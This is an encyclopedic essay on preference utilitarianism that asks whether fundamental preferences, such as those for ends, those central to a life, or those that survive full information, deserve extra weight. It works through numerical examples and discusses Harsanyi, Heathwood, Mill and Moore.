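# Weighting preferences by how fundamental they are in preference utilitarianism

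## What preference utilitarianism counts, and why some preferences seem to count for more

Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total preference satisfaction of everyone our choices affect. All forms of utilitarianism judge an act by how good its results are for everyone concerned, but they differ over what makes a result good. Nineteenth-century utilitarians judged results by pleasure and pain. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore judged them by states of mind he thought worth having in themselves, such as those of friendship and the enjoyment of art. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi used the name "preference utilitarianism" for the view that a society's good depends on the good of its members, and each member's good depends on what he or she personally prefers. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on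 Preferences*, also hold that the theory's account of intrinsic value distinguishes it, because it connects value with the satisfaction of what people want.

In this literature, to have a preference is to want something to be the case, or to want it more than something else. Many philosophers use "desire" to mean the same thing. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they feel anything as a result. If a woman wants her brother to recover from an illness, her preference is satisfied once he recovers, even if she never hears about it. Any relief she feels on hearing the news counts separately, to the extent that she wants to feel it.

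Preference utilitarianism rests on the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and objective-list theories, which hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Someone can accept the preference-satisfaction theory without being a utilitarian, for example if she cares more about how evenly welfare is spread than about how much of it there is.

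### Why count preferences at all

The main reason for holding the theory is that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she cares about. Philosophers call this principle internalism about well-being. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Peter Railton's statement that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must be something she would find in some degree compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit a person by giving her things she does not care about and never will. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, give the example of spinach. Popeye likes spinach, so he has a reason to get some, and giving him some makes the world a little better, other things equal. Mary dislikes it and does not believe that eating it would serve any of her other ends, so a morality that required us to give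 it to her anyway would seem dictatorial.

Objective-list theorists can reply that friendship and knowledge are good for nearly everyone. Heathwood answers that nearly everyone wants them, which would explain why they look like universal goods. If we imagine a strange person with no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they do nothing for him as that they benefit him anyway. Against hedonism, Harsanyi points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want actual money, success and love, and would not settle for the illusion of having them even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own happiness is secondary.

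However, internalism is weaker than the theory it supports. It rules out benefits to which a person would be wholly indifferent, but it does not imply that everything she wants is good for her, let alone determine how much each thing contributes. Railton's clause about being rational and aware also allows some actual wants to be set aside. So a person can accept the main reason for the theory without having a view on whether one preference should count for more than another.

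Thomas Hobbes stated a version of the idea in 1651, when he wrote that each man calls good whatever he desires. The theory had its strongest following among twentieth-century economists. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted in states of consciousness and used desires to measure them indirectly, while later ones took preference satisfaction to be welfare itself. Harsanyi defended this later view as a principle of "preference autonomy", by which an individual's own wants are the only ultimate criterion of what is good for that individual. Among moral philosophers, the best-known defenders are R. M. Hare, in his work of the early 1980s, and Peter Singer, who held the view for much of his career.

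### The sum

In its simplest form the theory can be written as a formula. Take each of a person's preferences in turn. Multiply its strength by the length of time for which she has it, count the result as positive if the preference is satisfied and negative if it is frustrated, and add up the results:

W = v₁s₁d₁ + v₂s₂d₂ + v₃s₃d₃ + …

W is the person's welfare. For each preference, s is its strength, d is its duration, and v is +1 for satisfaction and −1 for frustration. The social total is the sum of these figures over all the people affected:

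T = W(first person) + W(second person) + …

Almost everyone who accepts the theory gives more weight to stronger preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016) illustrate why in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* with a woman who strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a new bicycle. If we measured her welfare only by the number or percentage of her desires that were satisfied, we would wrongly conclude that getting only the job was as good for her as getting only the bicycle. The case for counting how long a person has a desire is less secure, and Heathwood reports no consensus on whether duration matters in its own right.

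Preference utilitarians can add up a person's desires one at a time, but the more common procedure, which Greaves and Lederman describe, starts from how the person ranks whole states of affairs. If a woman strongly wants a job and weakly wants a bicycle, this procedure represents both desires as a single preference for the job without the bicycle over the bicycle without the job. The two procedures can give different verdicts about the same life because, as Heathwood observes, a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction to one that contains more.

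Harsanyi's version is of this second kind. He assumes that each person's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, so that a "utility function" (a set of numbers assigned to outcomes) can represent them. He assumes that the preferences of someone judging from the moral point of view meet the same conditions. And he adds that if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. From these three assumptions he derives that moral value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

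W* = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every a greater than zero.

Here each U is one person's utility and each a is the weight given to that person. A fourth assumption, that morality treats different individuals equally, makes all the a's the same. Hare (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that giving equal weight to everybody's equal interests leads to utilitarianism.

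These arguments are about how to weight people. They support counting Ben's utility as much as Carla's, but they don't address whether his ambition to write a novel should contribute more to his utility than his wish for a window seat. Harsanyi does say society should give higher priority to intensely felt desires, and he treats a person's willingness to take risks for something as one sign of intensity. But that claim is about the strength of desires, which the sum already includes.

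Adding across people also requires a common scale, and this is the most disputed step in the formula. Emily and Faruk rank states of affairs differently, and their rankings don't obviously determine whether Emily's gain is larger than Faruk's loss. Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs the food most. He says we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. This assumes that people are psychologically much alike once we allow for such differences, which he admits no observation can directly test. Other writers have tried to ground the comparisons in "extended preferences", which are preferences about being one person, with that person's tastes and circumstances, rather than another. Greaves and Lederman argue that this fails because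 it conflicts with people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons without an answer, or brings in odd commitments about how welfare depends on preference. But they assume that some comparisons between people are true, and a theory that could not allow for any would have a serious problem whatever weights it used.

### Three principles of counting

Fehige and Wessels use "preferentialism" for the view that people act rationally when they do what they expect will best satisfy their own preferences, and morally when they do what will best satisfy everybody's. In its purest form, the moral part of this view consists of three principles about counting preferences.

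Preference utilitarianism counts every desire, so even a whim has some claim on us, though a small one. Fehige and Wessels open their volume with a passage from William James, who asks why any creature's demand, however slight, should not be satisfied for its own sake. He thinks that only another creature's contrary demand could show that it should not.

Preference utilitarianism counts only desires. Some people think that a beautiful landscape would make the world better even if no sentient being ever saw or gained from it, and Kant thought that criminals ought to be punished even if this helped nobody. A preference utilitarian gives weight to the landscape or the punishment only to the extent that somebody wants it or wants something it would bring about.

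Preference utilitarianism counts preferences equally, apart from differences in strength and duration. The object of a preference doesn't affect how much its satisfaction counts, a principle known as content neutrality. If one person wants to hear a string quartet and another wants to play pinball, equally strongly and for equally long, they have equal claims.

Few defenders of the theory accept all of this unchanged. Fehige and Wessels note that preferentialist moralities typically count only what people want for its own sake, and that some preferentialists would ignore malevolent preferences. Harsanyi, in his later paper, disregards preferences that rest on factual mistakes, and also "spurious" ones such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands repeatedly. Leaving a preference out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so these writers have already departed from equal counting. They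 face the same sort of question as someone who wants to give a preference double weight, namely what about the preference justifies that weight.

### Ana's four preferences

Suppose Ana, a student, wants to practise medicine for its own sake. She wants to pass an anatomy exam only because she cannot become a doctor without it. Every evening she wants a drink, but she also wishes she did not want it.

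Strength and duration may not be enough to explain why medicine seems to matter more to Ana's life than the drink does. Suppose, in made-up units, that her desire to practise medicine has a strength of 10 and her desire for the drink has a strength of 5. Over ten years of practice, she also has the drink every evening, and the desire for it lasts two hours each time. Over those 3,650 evenings, the drink contributes 3,650 × 2 × 5 = 36,500 to her welfare. The contribution from medicine depends on how we time the desire. If the desire continues day and night, even while she sleeps, it contributes 3,650 × 24 × 10 = 876,000, which is 24 times as much as the drink. If we count it only while it is on her mind, at half an hour a day, it contributes 3,650 × 0.5 × 10 = 18,250, which is half as much as the drink.

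A friend of Ana's would probably not wait for that rule to be settled. He would say that medicine is the more fundamental of the two preferences. The word can mean several things:

- Wanted for its own sake: Ana wants to practise medicine in this way, and wants to pass the exam only as a means.
- Central to a life: her choices of what to study, where to live and how to spend her days depend on medicine, and little depends on the drink.
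- About a whole life: she wants her life to be a doctor's life, whereas the drink concerns one evening.
- About one's own preferences: her wish not to want the drink is a wish about another of her desires.
- Surviving full information: she might still want to practise medicine if she vividly appreciated what the work and the drinking would each do to her, and might no longer want the drink.
- Urgent: a patient in severe pain wants relief, and this seems more pressing than anything that Ana wants.

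Several of these have established names. Fehige and Wessels mention intrinsic preferences, global preferences (which concern a substantial part of one's life), metapreferences, and rational preferences, which often means those formed with a full grasp of what one wants. Harsanyi calls the preferences a person would have with all the relevant information "more fundamental" than the ones she actually has.

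These senses pick out different preferences. Ana wants both medicine and the drink for their own sake, so being wanted for its own sake distinguishes medicine from the exam but not from the drink. Her wish to stop wanting a drink is about her own preferences, but she may have it only because drinking interferes with her studies, which would make it a preference for a means. Harsanyi's discussion of drug addiction shows how much the choice of sense can matter. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seriously wants to stop, Harsanyi treats this as his real preference, even though he seldom resists the urge. If the addict reflects just as carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi draws the opposite conclusion. A nightly drink need not be an addiction, but the same reasoning would apply to Ana. The verdict would depend on what she concluded,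 not on a general rule that drinks matter less than careers.

Her friend could defend his judgement by saying that Ana wants to be a doctor more than she wants a drink, but preference utilitarianism already counts how strong each preference is. He could say instead that healing the sick is a better thing to want than a glass of wine, but then he would be relying on a value that does not come from Ana's preferences, which the theory was meant to avoid. It is therefore unclear what would justify giving extra weight to her wish to be a doctor.

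## The objection that such weights bring in values that are not preferences

Ana's friend faces a difficulty that confronts anyone who wants to give fundamental preferences extra weight. A weight here is a factor by which we multiply the satisfaction of a preference before adding it to the total, so a preference with a weight of 2 counts double. Critics can argue as follows that a preference utilitarian has no business using such factors:

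1. On the preference-satisfaction theory, an outcome is good for a person only because it satisfies her preferences. Any reason for giving one of them extra weight must therefore come from her preferences as well.
2. The strength of a preference already records how much she wants something. If a weight tracks how much she wants it, the weight is redundant.
3. A weight might instead go to a whole class of preferences, such as those about her life as a whole. If she has not given that class priority herself, the theorist has favoured it on a ground she did not supply, and the weight is ad hoc.
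4. A weight might depend on what the preference is for, so that a desire to heal the sick counts for more than an equally strong desire for wine. Healing then has some value apart from anyone's wanting it, which is objective value under another name.
5. Every weight does one of these things, so preference utilitarians should not use any.

On this argument, a proposed weight fails if it counts again what the preference's strength already reflects, favours a class of preferences without a reason, or depends on what the preference is for. A defender of weights could show that the measure of strength leaves out something about what the person wants, which the weight restores. Or she could find a reason to favour some preferences that would hold whatever they were for.

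A redundant weight can still distort the result. Suppose Ben's preference for writing a novel has a strength of 10, his preferences for eight small comforts have a strength of 2 each, and he has to choose between the novel and all eight comforts. The comforts total 16, so they outweigh the novel. Now suppose a theorist weights each preference by its importance to Ben, and measures importance by how much he wants the thing. This squares each strength, giving 10² = 100 for the novel and 8 × 2² = 32 for the comforts. The novel now outweighs the comforts, although the theorist has learned nothing new about Ben.

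Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, describes a case in which favouring a class of preferences looks arbitrary. A severe religious upbringing has left someone with a general preference against certain innocent pleasures that he regularly gets. This preference is about his life as a whole, but it is weaker than his daily desires for the pleasures, and Heathwood sees no reason why it should override them. A theory that adds up all of a person's desires already includes the ones about his whole life, each at its own strength. A defender of weights could reply that the man himself gives this preference priority. If he does, the extra weight has a basis in what he wants, but his wish to give the preference priority is itself a preference, and a full measure of strength should include it.

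Appeals to objective value can be hard to notice. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Some desire theorists hope that nobody with full and vivid information would want to live like this. Heathwood answers that the desire could survive such information. He reports a suspicion that theorists who expect otherwise are unconsciously assuming that being informed rids people of desires for things that are not good to get, which would require goods that do not depend on desire. David Enoch also asks why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes should want to correct those attitudes at all.

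### Content neutrality

The complaint about objective value assumes that content neutrality is correct. Fehige and Wessels's example of Popeye and Mary shows why someone might accept it. Spinach does Mary no good, so it seems to do Popeye good only because he wants it. Suppose Mary wants chocolate just as much as Popeye wants spinach, and someone says his preference should count for more because spinach is the better thing to want. This implies that spinach adds some value of its own, yet it added none for Mary.

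This argument is not conclusive. A person could hold that spinach adds extra value, but only for people who want it. Heathwood calls theories like this, which combine subjective and objective elements, hybrid theories, and suspects that Derek Parfit found them the most attractive. A hybrid theorist can agree that nothing benefits a person who is indifferent to it, so she can accept the main reason for holding a preference theory while rejecting content neutrality. The passage from William James that Fehige and Wessels quote would rule out her view, but it is close to a statement of content neutrality, so she would need a further reason to accept it.

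In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips says the preference theory appeals to people as a default view because attempts to rank truth, beauty, knowledge, friendship and virtue against each other seem hopeless, whereas everyone wants their preferences satisfied. The theory also seems democratic, because it treats pushpin, a simple game that Jeremy Bentham compared with poetry, as being as good as poetry if people want it as much. Philips does not accept the theory, but his point applies to weights based on a preference's content, because someone who counts the desire for poetry double has to defend the claim that poetry is twice as good as pushpin.

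Williams (2016), in *Preferences' Significance Does Not Depend on Their Content*, defends neutrality against theorists who leave out preferences with certain contents. Hare, for example, counted only preferences about what happens at the time one has them. Williams argues that we should also count preferences about other times, about things outside one's own life, and even about what is merely possible. A theorist could include all of these and still give some more weight than others. But if a preference's content can't justify a weight of zero, we would need an explanation of how it could justify a weight of one half.

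Content neutrality has unattractive consequences when people want cruel things. Heathwood suggests that a desire theorist could accept that a person who wants to torture kittens is no worse off for it, and add that we can still criticise the desire morally and aesthetically. This reply works for someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory only as an account of welfare. It is harder for a preference utilitarian to use, because on her view the moral criticism must also rest on preferences. She can point to the kittens' strong preference not to suffer, which would usually outweigh the torturer's. But she abandons neutrality if she gives the cruel desire no weight because it is cruel.

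### When a weight reverses someone's ranking

Weights can also make the theory rank options differently from the person whose good it is supposed to measure. Suppose Grace has a free year. She wants to write a history of her family with a strength of 4 and to sail round Scotland with a strength of 6. She can do only one, so she prefers to sail. A theorist decides that the preference for writing the history is more fundamental and doubles its weight. It now counts for 2 × 4 = 8, against 6 for sailing, so the theory implies that writing the history would be better for her. Any weight above 1.5 would have this effect, because 1.5 × 4 = 6. The ranking also reverses if we subtract the frustrated preference. Before the weighting, sailing scores 6 − 4 = 2 and writing scores 4 − 6 = −2. Afterwards, sailing scores 6 − 8 = −2 and writing scores 8 − 6 = 2.

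The same thing can happen to a whole population. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can build either a library or a swimming pool, and every resident wants the library with a strength of 4 and the pool with a strength of 6. The unweighted totals are 4,000 for the library and 6,000 for the pool. If we double the weight of preferences for the library, its total rises to 8,000, and the theory requires the town to build it even though every resident prefers the pool.

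This conflicts with the Pareto principle. In its weak form, the principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. In its strong form, the first is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second. It is hard to see how a preference utilitarian could reject the weak form, because if preferences are the only source of value and everyone prefers the pool, nothing counts in favour of the library.

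The strong form is also one of the assumptions Harsanyi used to derive his weighted sum of utilities, so a theorist who gives the library double weight cannot rely on that derivation. Harsanyi's formula contains weights, but each multiplies the whole of one person's utility. If we double all of Grace's numbers, we get 8 for writing and 12 for sailing, and her ranking stays the same. If we double only the number for writing, we get 8 and 6, which no longer represent her preference for sailing.

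The example assumes that the strengths of Grace's preferences add up to her overall ranking (the order in which she places complete outcomes, all things considered). Whether they do depends partly on how preference and desire are related. *Preference as Desire* contrasts two views. On the first, which is orthodox among economists and decision theorists, preference is the more basic attitude and desire reduces to it. We then work out strengths from a person's rankings, so strengths and rankings will agree if we have done it properly. On the second, which the paper defends, desire is basic and preference reduces to it. Grace's preference for sailing then consists in wanting it more, so her ranking still follows the strength of her desires for the two alternatives. But each alternative is a whole year of her life with many parts, and her desires for the parts may not add up to her desire for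 the whole.

Philips gives a reason to think they often don't. Most of us want a balance between the things we care about, so how much we want one depends on how much we have of the others. Someone might prefer being loved to excitement up to a point, and after that prefer more excitement to having one more person who loves her. A fixed strength for each desire would misrepresent her ranking, even if multiplied by a fixed weight. We would have to look at how she ranks combinations of love and excitement.

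A defender of weights can answer the example by taking strength to mean felt intensity, which is how strongly a desire feels when it is on someone's mind. Perhaps the thought of sailing excites Grace more than the thought of writing, at 6 against 4, but when she considers everything she would rather write. Sailing would then come out better for her on the unweighted sum, and doubling the weight of the history would restore her own ranking instead of overruling it. The same could be true of Ana, whose craving for a drink may feel more intense at nine in the evening than her wish to practise medicine ever does.

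However, this reply gives up most of what the weights were supposed to do. Doubling is correct only because Grace prefers to write. If her sister feels both desires as intensely as Grace does but would rather sail, doubling gives the wrong answer for her. So we can't conclude that preferences for writing family histories, or fundamental preferences in general, should count double. We also wouldn't need the weight if we measured strength by Grace's considered ranking, which is roughly what James Griffin recommends when he denies that strength is felt intensity.

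### Conflicts without any weights

The outcome a person most prefers can also have a lower unweighted sum of desire satisfaction than another outcome. Heathwood uses this to answer an objection about self-sacrifice. A desire theory seems to imply that a well-informed woman who voluntarily does what she most wants has done what is best for her, so nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good. Heathwood replies that the outcome she most prefers may satisfy her desires less overall than another she could have chosen. For example, a father might take a dull job in a distant city because he most wants to pay for his daughter's education. He gets what he most wants, but over the next ten years the job might frustrate so many of his other desires that his total satisfaction is lower than if he had stayed at home.

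Heathwood's later guide contains a more extreme case. A billionaire offers you a permanent new life, with a city, friends and a career that don't appeal to you. He also offers a drug that will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would come to have. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, although he would refuse it himself and does not think refusing is irrational. If everyone received this offer and refused it, an unweighted sum could still imply that they would all have been better off accepting. So even the unweighted theory can violate the Pareto principle, at least if we apply the principle to the preferences people have when they choose.

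This weakens the objection from Grace's ranking, because a preference utilitarian who accepts Heathwood's verdict cannot reject a weight merely because it leads to a conclusion the person would not have chosen. But the new life has a higher total because it contains more desires that the person actually has and that come true. Doubling the weight of the family history adds four units without changing any desire Grace has or will have, or what happens to it, so the extra units don't correspond to anything she wants.

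Someone who never wants to overrule a person's ranking can avoid both kinds of conflict by using the ranking itself instead of adding up separate desires. But then there are no separate desires in the calculation to weight.

### Mill's higher pleasures

Hedonists had a similar dispute about whether some pleasures should count for more than others. Bentham measured a pleasure by its quantity, which depends chiefly on intensity and duration when the pleasure is considered by itself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that quality matters as well. By his test of quality, one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. Mill thought that such people prefer pleasures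 that use our higher faculties, like the intellect, to merely bodily ones.

Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that this was no longer hedonism. If quality counts, something that is not present in all pleasures must be good as an end, so pleasure is not the only good. He argued by analogy that if colour were our only end, we could have no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour. Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, distinguishes this from F. H. Bradley's objection that counting quality is inconsistent with aiming at the greatest amount of pleasure.

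Both objections apply to weighted preferences with little change. Moore's would be that the weights bring in a value other than preference satisfaction. Bradley's would be that it is unclear what we are maximising, since "the greatest total preference satisfaction" no longer has an obvious meaning once some satisfactions count for more than their strength alone would justify.

Mill's defenders have an answer to each. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity are independent properties of pleasures that we can trade off against each other, as we do with wine. A person may think one glass of an excellent wine is worth two of an ordinary one without thinking it better than any amount of ordinary wine. If this is right, it answers Bradley's worry about the greatest amount, because the rate at which we trade quality against quantity, such as a weight of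 2, lets us put both on one scale.

Fletcher argues against Moore that quality could be an intrinsic property of a pleasure, just as intensity is. The pleasure's value would then still depend only on the pleasure itself, and Moore gives no clear reason why intensity and duration should be the only intrinsic properties that matter. Fletcher also points out that Moore believed in "organic unities", which are wholes that can be worth more than the sum of their parts. Suppose a pleasure is worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty is worth nothing in itself. Moore's theory allows the two together to be worth 10, while the same pleasure combined with the use of a lower faculty is worth only 5. Riley (2009), in *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?*, defends his reading of Mill against Geoffrey Scarre, whose objections he considers similar in spirit to those of Bradley and Moore. According to *Early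 Criticisms of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, opinion has shifted somewhat towards Mill, and commentators such as Skorupski and Donner have taken his side.

These answers are of limited help to a preference utilitarian. Fletcher claims only that Mill's view is consistent, and he says this would be true even if the view were unmotivated and false. A theory that doubled the weight of every preference formed on a Tuesday would also be consistent. Consistency answers the charge that the theory contradicts itself, but a preference utilitarian still needs a reason to choose one set of weights over another.

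Mill's reason for ranking some pleasures above others consists of people's preferences, so a preference utilitarian might hope to borrow it. But she would have to decide whose preferences to use. Suppose most people who know both string quartets and pinball prefer quartets, while Carla, who also knows both, prefers pinball. If the majority's preference gives quartets extra weight in Carla's life, other people's tastes override her own about what is good for her. If Carla's own preference is used instead, it is already in her ranking, so the extra weight is redundant.

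### Structure and content

Defenders of weights can reply that some standards for preferences are not views about what people should want. Suppose Emily prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. We can ask Emily to make her preferences consistent without telling her which drink is best. Coherence in this sense is a standard for how preferences fit together, and it seems quite different from the claim that poetry is better than pushpin.

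Philips objects to restrictions of this kind. He argues that counting only rational preferences implies that rationality itself is good, and that if we can argue for that, we could equally argue for happiness, musicality or humour. He adds that we would correct people's preferences only if we thought they were badly aimed, which implies that some things are better to aim at than others. This fails as an objection to requiring consistency, because we need Emily's ranking to be consistent to tell what would satisfy her, and we can think so without believing that consistency improves her life. The objection is harder to answer when we correct preferences for ignorance, because an ignorant person's ranking can be consistent. But even if we accept the need for consistency, it gives us no reason to count coherent preferences double, because once Emily's ranking is consistent, there is nothing left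 for a weight to correct.

Autonomy is a more promising ground for a weight. Heathwood mentions the objection that if subliminal advertising makes someone want a silly gadget, getting it may not benefit him. We could respond by giving less weight to preferences that come from manipulation. This respects content neutrality, because someone who wanted the same gadget after thinking about it for himself would get full weight. But we need a reason why the origin of a preference should matter. If Faruk wants the gadget because of the advertising, he might be angry to discover this and want to be rid of the desire. His own preferences would then give us a reason to discount it. But suppose he learns everything about the advertising, still wants the gadget, and doesn't mind how he came to want it. If we discount his desire even then, we are treating autonomy as an objective value, good for him whether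 or not he cares about it.

We can check whether a weight depends on structure by keeping the structure and changing the object. A theorist might say that Ana's desire to practise medicine deserves extra weight because so much of her life depends on it. Rawls's grass-counter has organised his life around counting grass in the same way. If the theorist gives his desire the same extra weight, her criterion is structural, although we can still ask her to justify it. If she hesitates because counting grass is pointless, she was weighting Ana's desire partly by the value of medicine.

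### Whether the objection proves too much

A more ambitious reply is that the objection would also refute preference utilitarianism without weights. The unweighted theory adds up satisfactions and counts a unit of Carla's satisfaction as much as a unit of Ben's. Neither rule is a preference, and nobody has to want us to follow them. If rules for counting must come from people's preferences, the objection applies as much to the unweighted theory as to the weighted one.

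Liberty Fund's *A Critique of Preferentism* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the theory. It argues that utilitarian considerations do not themselves call for equal respect for preferences, which is instead a formal element that the theory starts from. The essay considers it arbitrary to respect preferences equally at the foundation and then simply maximise their satisfaction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* lists other questions that remain open even for someone sympathetic to the theory: which entities count as agents, how to weigh them, and how to compare the strengths of their preferences. It also finds a tension between weighting each side by its power and weighting it by its numbers when the theory is used to settle moral disagreements.

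Even within one life, we need a rule for combining satisfied and frustrated preferences, and the meaning of "satisfaction" does not determine which rule to use. Philips compares a rural gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them with an urban professional who has many more and satisfies a smaller share. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the gardener satisfies 18 of her 20 preferences and the professional satisfies 70 of her 100, all equally strong. If we subtract frustrations from satisfactions, the professional does better, with 70 − 30 = 40 against 18 − 2 = 16. If we go by the proportion satisfied, the gardener does better, with 90 per cent against 70 per cent.

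At some point, a preference utilitarian has to accept a rule for counting or combining preferences on grounds other than preference. If we asked everyone how they would like us to count preferences, they would disagree, and we would need a rule for combining their answers. If 60 per cent mildly preferred equal counting and 40 per cent strongly preferred something else, a majority vote and a sum of strengths might lead to different rules. Asking people which of those methods they prefer would raise the same problem.

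A critic of weights can grant all this and still say that equal counting is the natural starting point, so anyone who departs from it must give a reason. Liberty Fund's essay gives her some support. It points out that if we drop equality, somebody has to decide whose preferences are more worthy of promotion, and it asks by what authority and standard they would decide. But equal counting could mean giving equal weight to each preference, to each unit of strength, or to each person, and these can lead to different results.

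A weight can be legitimate without being a preference itself. Whether it needs support from outside a person's preferences depends on what we are comparing. When we choose between two things for Grace, we can usually consult her own ranking, and anyone who applies a weight that goes against it has to explain why her ranking should not settle what is good for her. But her ranking may give no answer, as when she cannot compare two very different lives, or when she will want different things in ten years. In those cases we need a rule that she has not given us.

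No single person's ranking could settle a choice between Emily and Faruk, and every rule for making it, including equal counting, needs a moral argument. This leaves more room for weights between people than within a life, although a weight on a kind of preference can still go against everyone's preferences at once, as in the library case. T. M. Scanlon argued that the urgency of a person's claim on others need not match how strongly she wants what she is claiming. A preference utilitarian may have good reasons to disagree, but she can't dismiss urgency just because it isn't a preference, since the equality she relies on isn't one either.

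## Preferences for ends and preferences for means

Ana's preference for practising medicine is fundamental in one sense, because her wish to pass the anatomy exam depends on it. Nearly all desire theorists count the preference for medicine but give no weight to the one for the exam.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, calls a desire basic if a person wants something for its own sake, and not merely for something else that it will lead to or otherwise realise. A desire is derivative if a person has it only because she wants something else and believes that satisfying the desire will help to bring that about. For example, someone may want to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. Many writers call basic desires "intrinsic" and derivative ones "instrumental".

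We can often tell a basic preference from a preference for a means by imagining two outcomes that differ only in whether the person gets the thing in question. Suppose Ana becomes a doctor in both outcomes, with the same skills and the same memories of her training. In one she passes the exam, and in the other the school loses her paper and admits her anyway. If she doesn't care which outcome she gets, she has no basic preference for passing. This test works better than asking whether she would stop wanting to pass if her beliefs changed, because new beliefs can also destroy a basic preference. A man who wanted to eat oysters only for their own sake might lose all interest after reading about how they live.

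A basic preference need not be strong, lasting or admirable. Ana's wish for a drink in the evening is basic, whereas a diabetic's wish for insulin is usually derivative, even though her life depends on it.

### Snow and pineapples

Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains, but only so that the skiing will be good when she goes there. It snows, but she has to cancel her trip. Getting the snow she wanted doesn't seem to have benefited her at all.

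If she cancels the trip before it snows, she presumably stops wanting snow, and a theory that counts only the preferences people still have when they are satisfied would already give the right answer. So suppose that it snows on Monday, while she is still looking forward to the trip, and that she breaks her ankle on Wednesday. She got snow when she wanted it. To explain why this did her no good, we have to consider why she wanted it.

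Fehige and Wessels describe a traveller who goes to Alaska to see pineapple plantations, a case that avoids the problem of timing. Alaska has none, but he believes it does, and he still wants to be there when he steps off the plane. If every satisfied preference benefited him, arriving would partly make up for the missing pineapples. But he wanted to be in Alaska only for the pineapples, so arriving gave him nothing he cared about.

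The usual response is to count only basic preferences. Heathwood wrote in 2005 that all parties to the debate seemed to agree on this, citing Richard Brandt and Derek Parfit. The restriction also excludes some mistaken preferences without asking what the person would want if she knew more, because a false belief about means can produce only a derivative preference. But it still counts a basic preference that someone would lose on learning the facts.

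The exam can still be important to Ana even if we give it no weight of its own. Heathwood distinguishes what is bad for someone in itself from what is bad for her all things considered, meaning that her life would go worse with it than without it. The same distinction applies to what is good for her. If passing leads to a medical career, it may be one of the best things that ever happens to Ana, but all of that benefit comes from the career and whatever else she wants for its own sake.

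### Counting the same thing twice

If we count preferences for means separately, a person's welfare depends on how many steps her plans contain. Suppose Ana has a preference of strength 10 for practising medicine, ignoring duration for simplicity. She is sure that she will become a doctor if she passes the exam and won't if she fails, so her preference for passing also has a strength of 10. If she passes and becomes a doctor, counting both preferences gives her a welfare of 10 + 10 = 20.

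Suppose the school splits the exam into four papers and requires students to pass them all. When Ana thinks about any one paper, she is confident of passing the other three, so she wants to pass each with a strength of 10. Her total rises to 10 + (4 × 10) = 50, even though the questions, the anatomy she learns and her later career are all the same. If the higher total were a real gain, the school could greatly benefit its students just by splitting the exam into more papers.

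Counting both preferences gives an equally strange result when only the basic one is satisfied. Suppose Ana fails one exam, but the school waives the requirement and she becomes a doctor anyway. Her total is then −10 + 10 = 0, which implies that she is no better off than if she had never cared about medicine. Counting only the basic preference gives 10.

Counting preferences for means also distorts comparisons between people. Suppose Ben's preference for writing a novel has a strength of 12, and he needs only time to write it. We can help either Ben or Ana, but not both. If we count only basic preferences, we should help Ben, because 12 is more than 10. If we also count Ana's preferences for writing her four papers, we should help Ana, by 50 to 12. Ana would win because the path to her career has more stages, even though Ben wants to write his novel more than she wants her career.

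This problem arises when we add up preferences one at a time. If we instead start from Ana's ranking of complete outcomes, we never count the exam separately. She is indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in whether she passed, so any numbers that represent her ranking will give both the same value.

### How a means inherits its strength

Decision theory explains why the strength of a preference for a means contains nothing new. On the standard account, the value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

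EU(act) = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

Here each U is the utility of an outcome and each p is the probability the person assigns to that outcome if she performs the act. Heathwood points out that F. P. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926), an early work in this tradition, defined "goods" as the things a person "ultimately" desires. The utilities therefore come from what the person ultimately wants, and her beliefs determine how much each utility contributes to the value of an act.

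Suppose Ana now thinks that passing the exam would give her only a 60 per cent chance of becoming a doctor, and that failing would give her none. If we set the utility of practising medicine at 10 and of not doing so at 0, passing has an expected utility of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 for her and failing has 0. Her preference for passing should therefore have a strength of 6. If she then hears that hospitals are hiring half as many doctors, and her estimate falls to 30 per cent, that strength should fall to 3, even though she wants to be a doctor as much as before.

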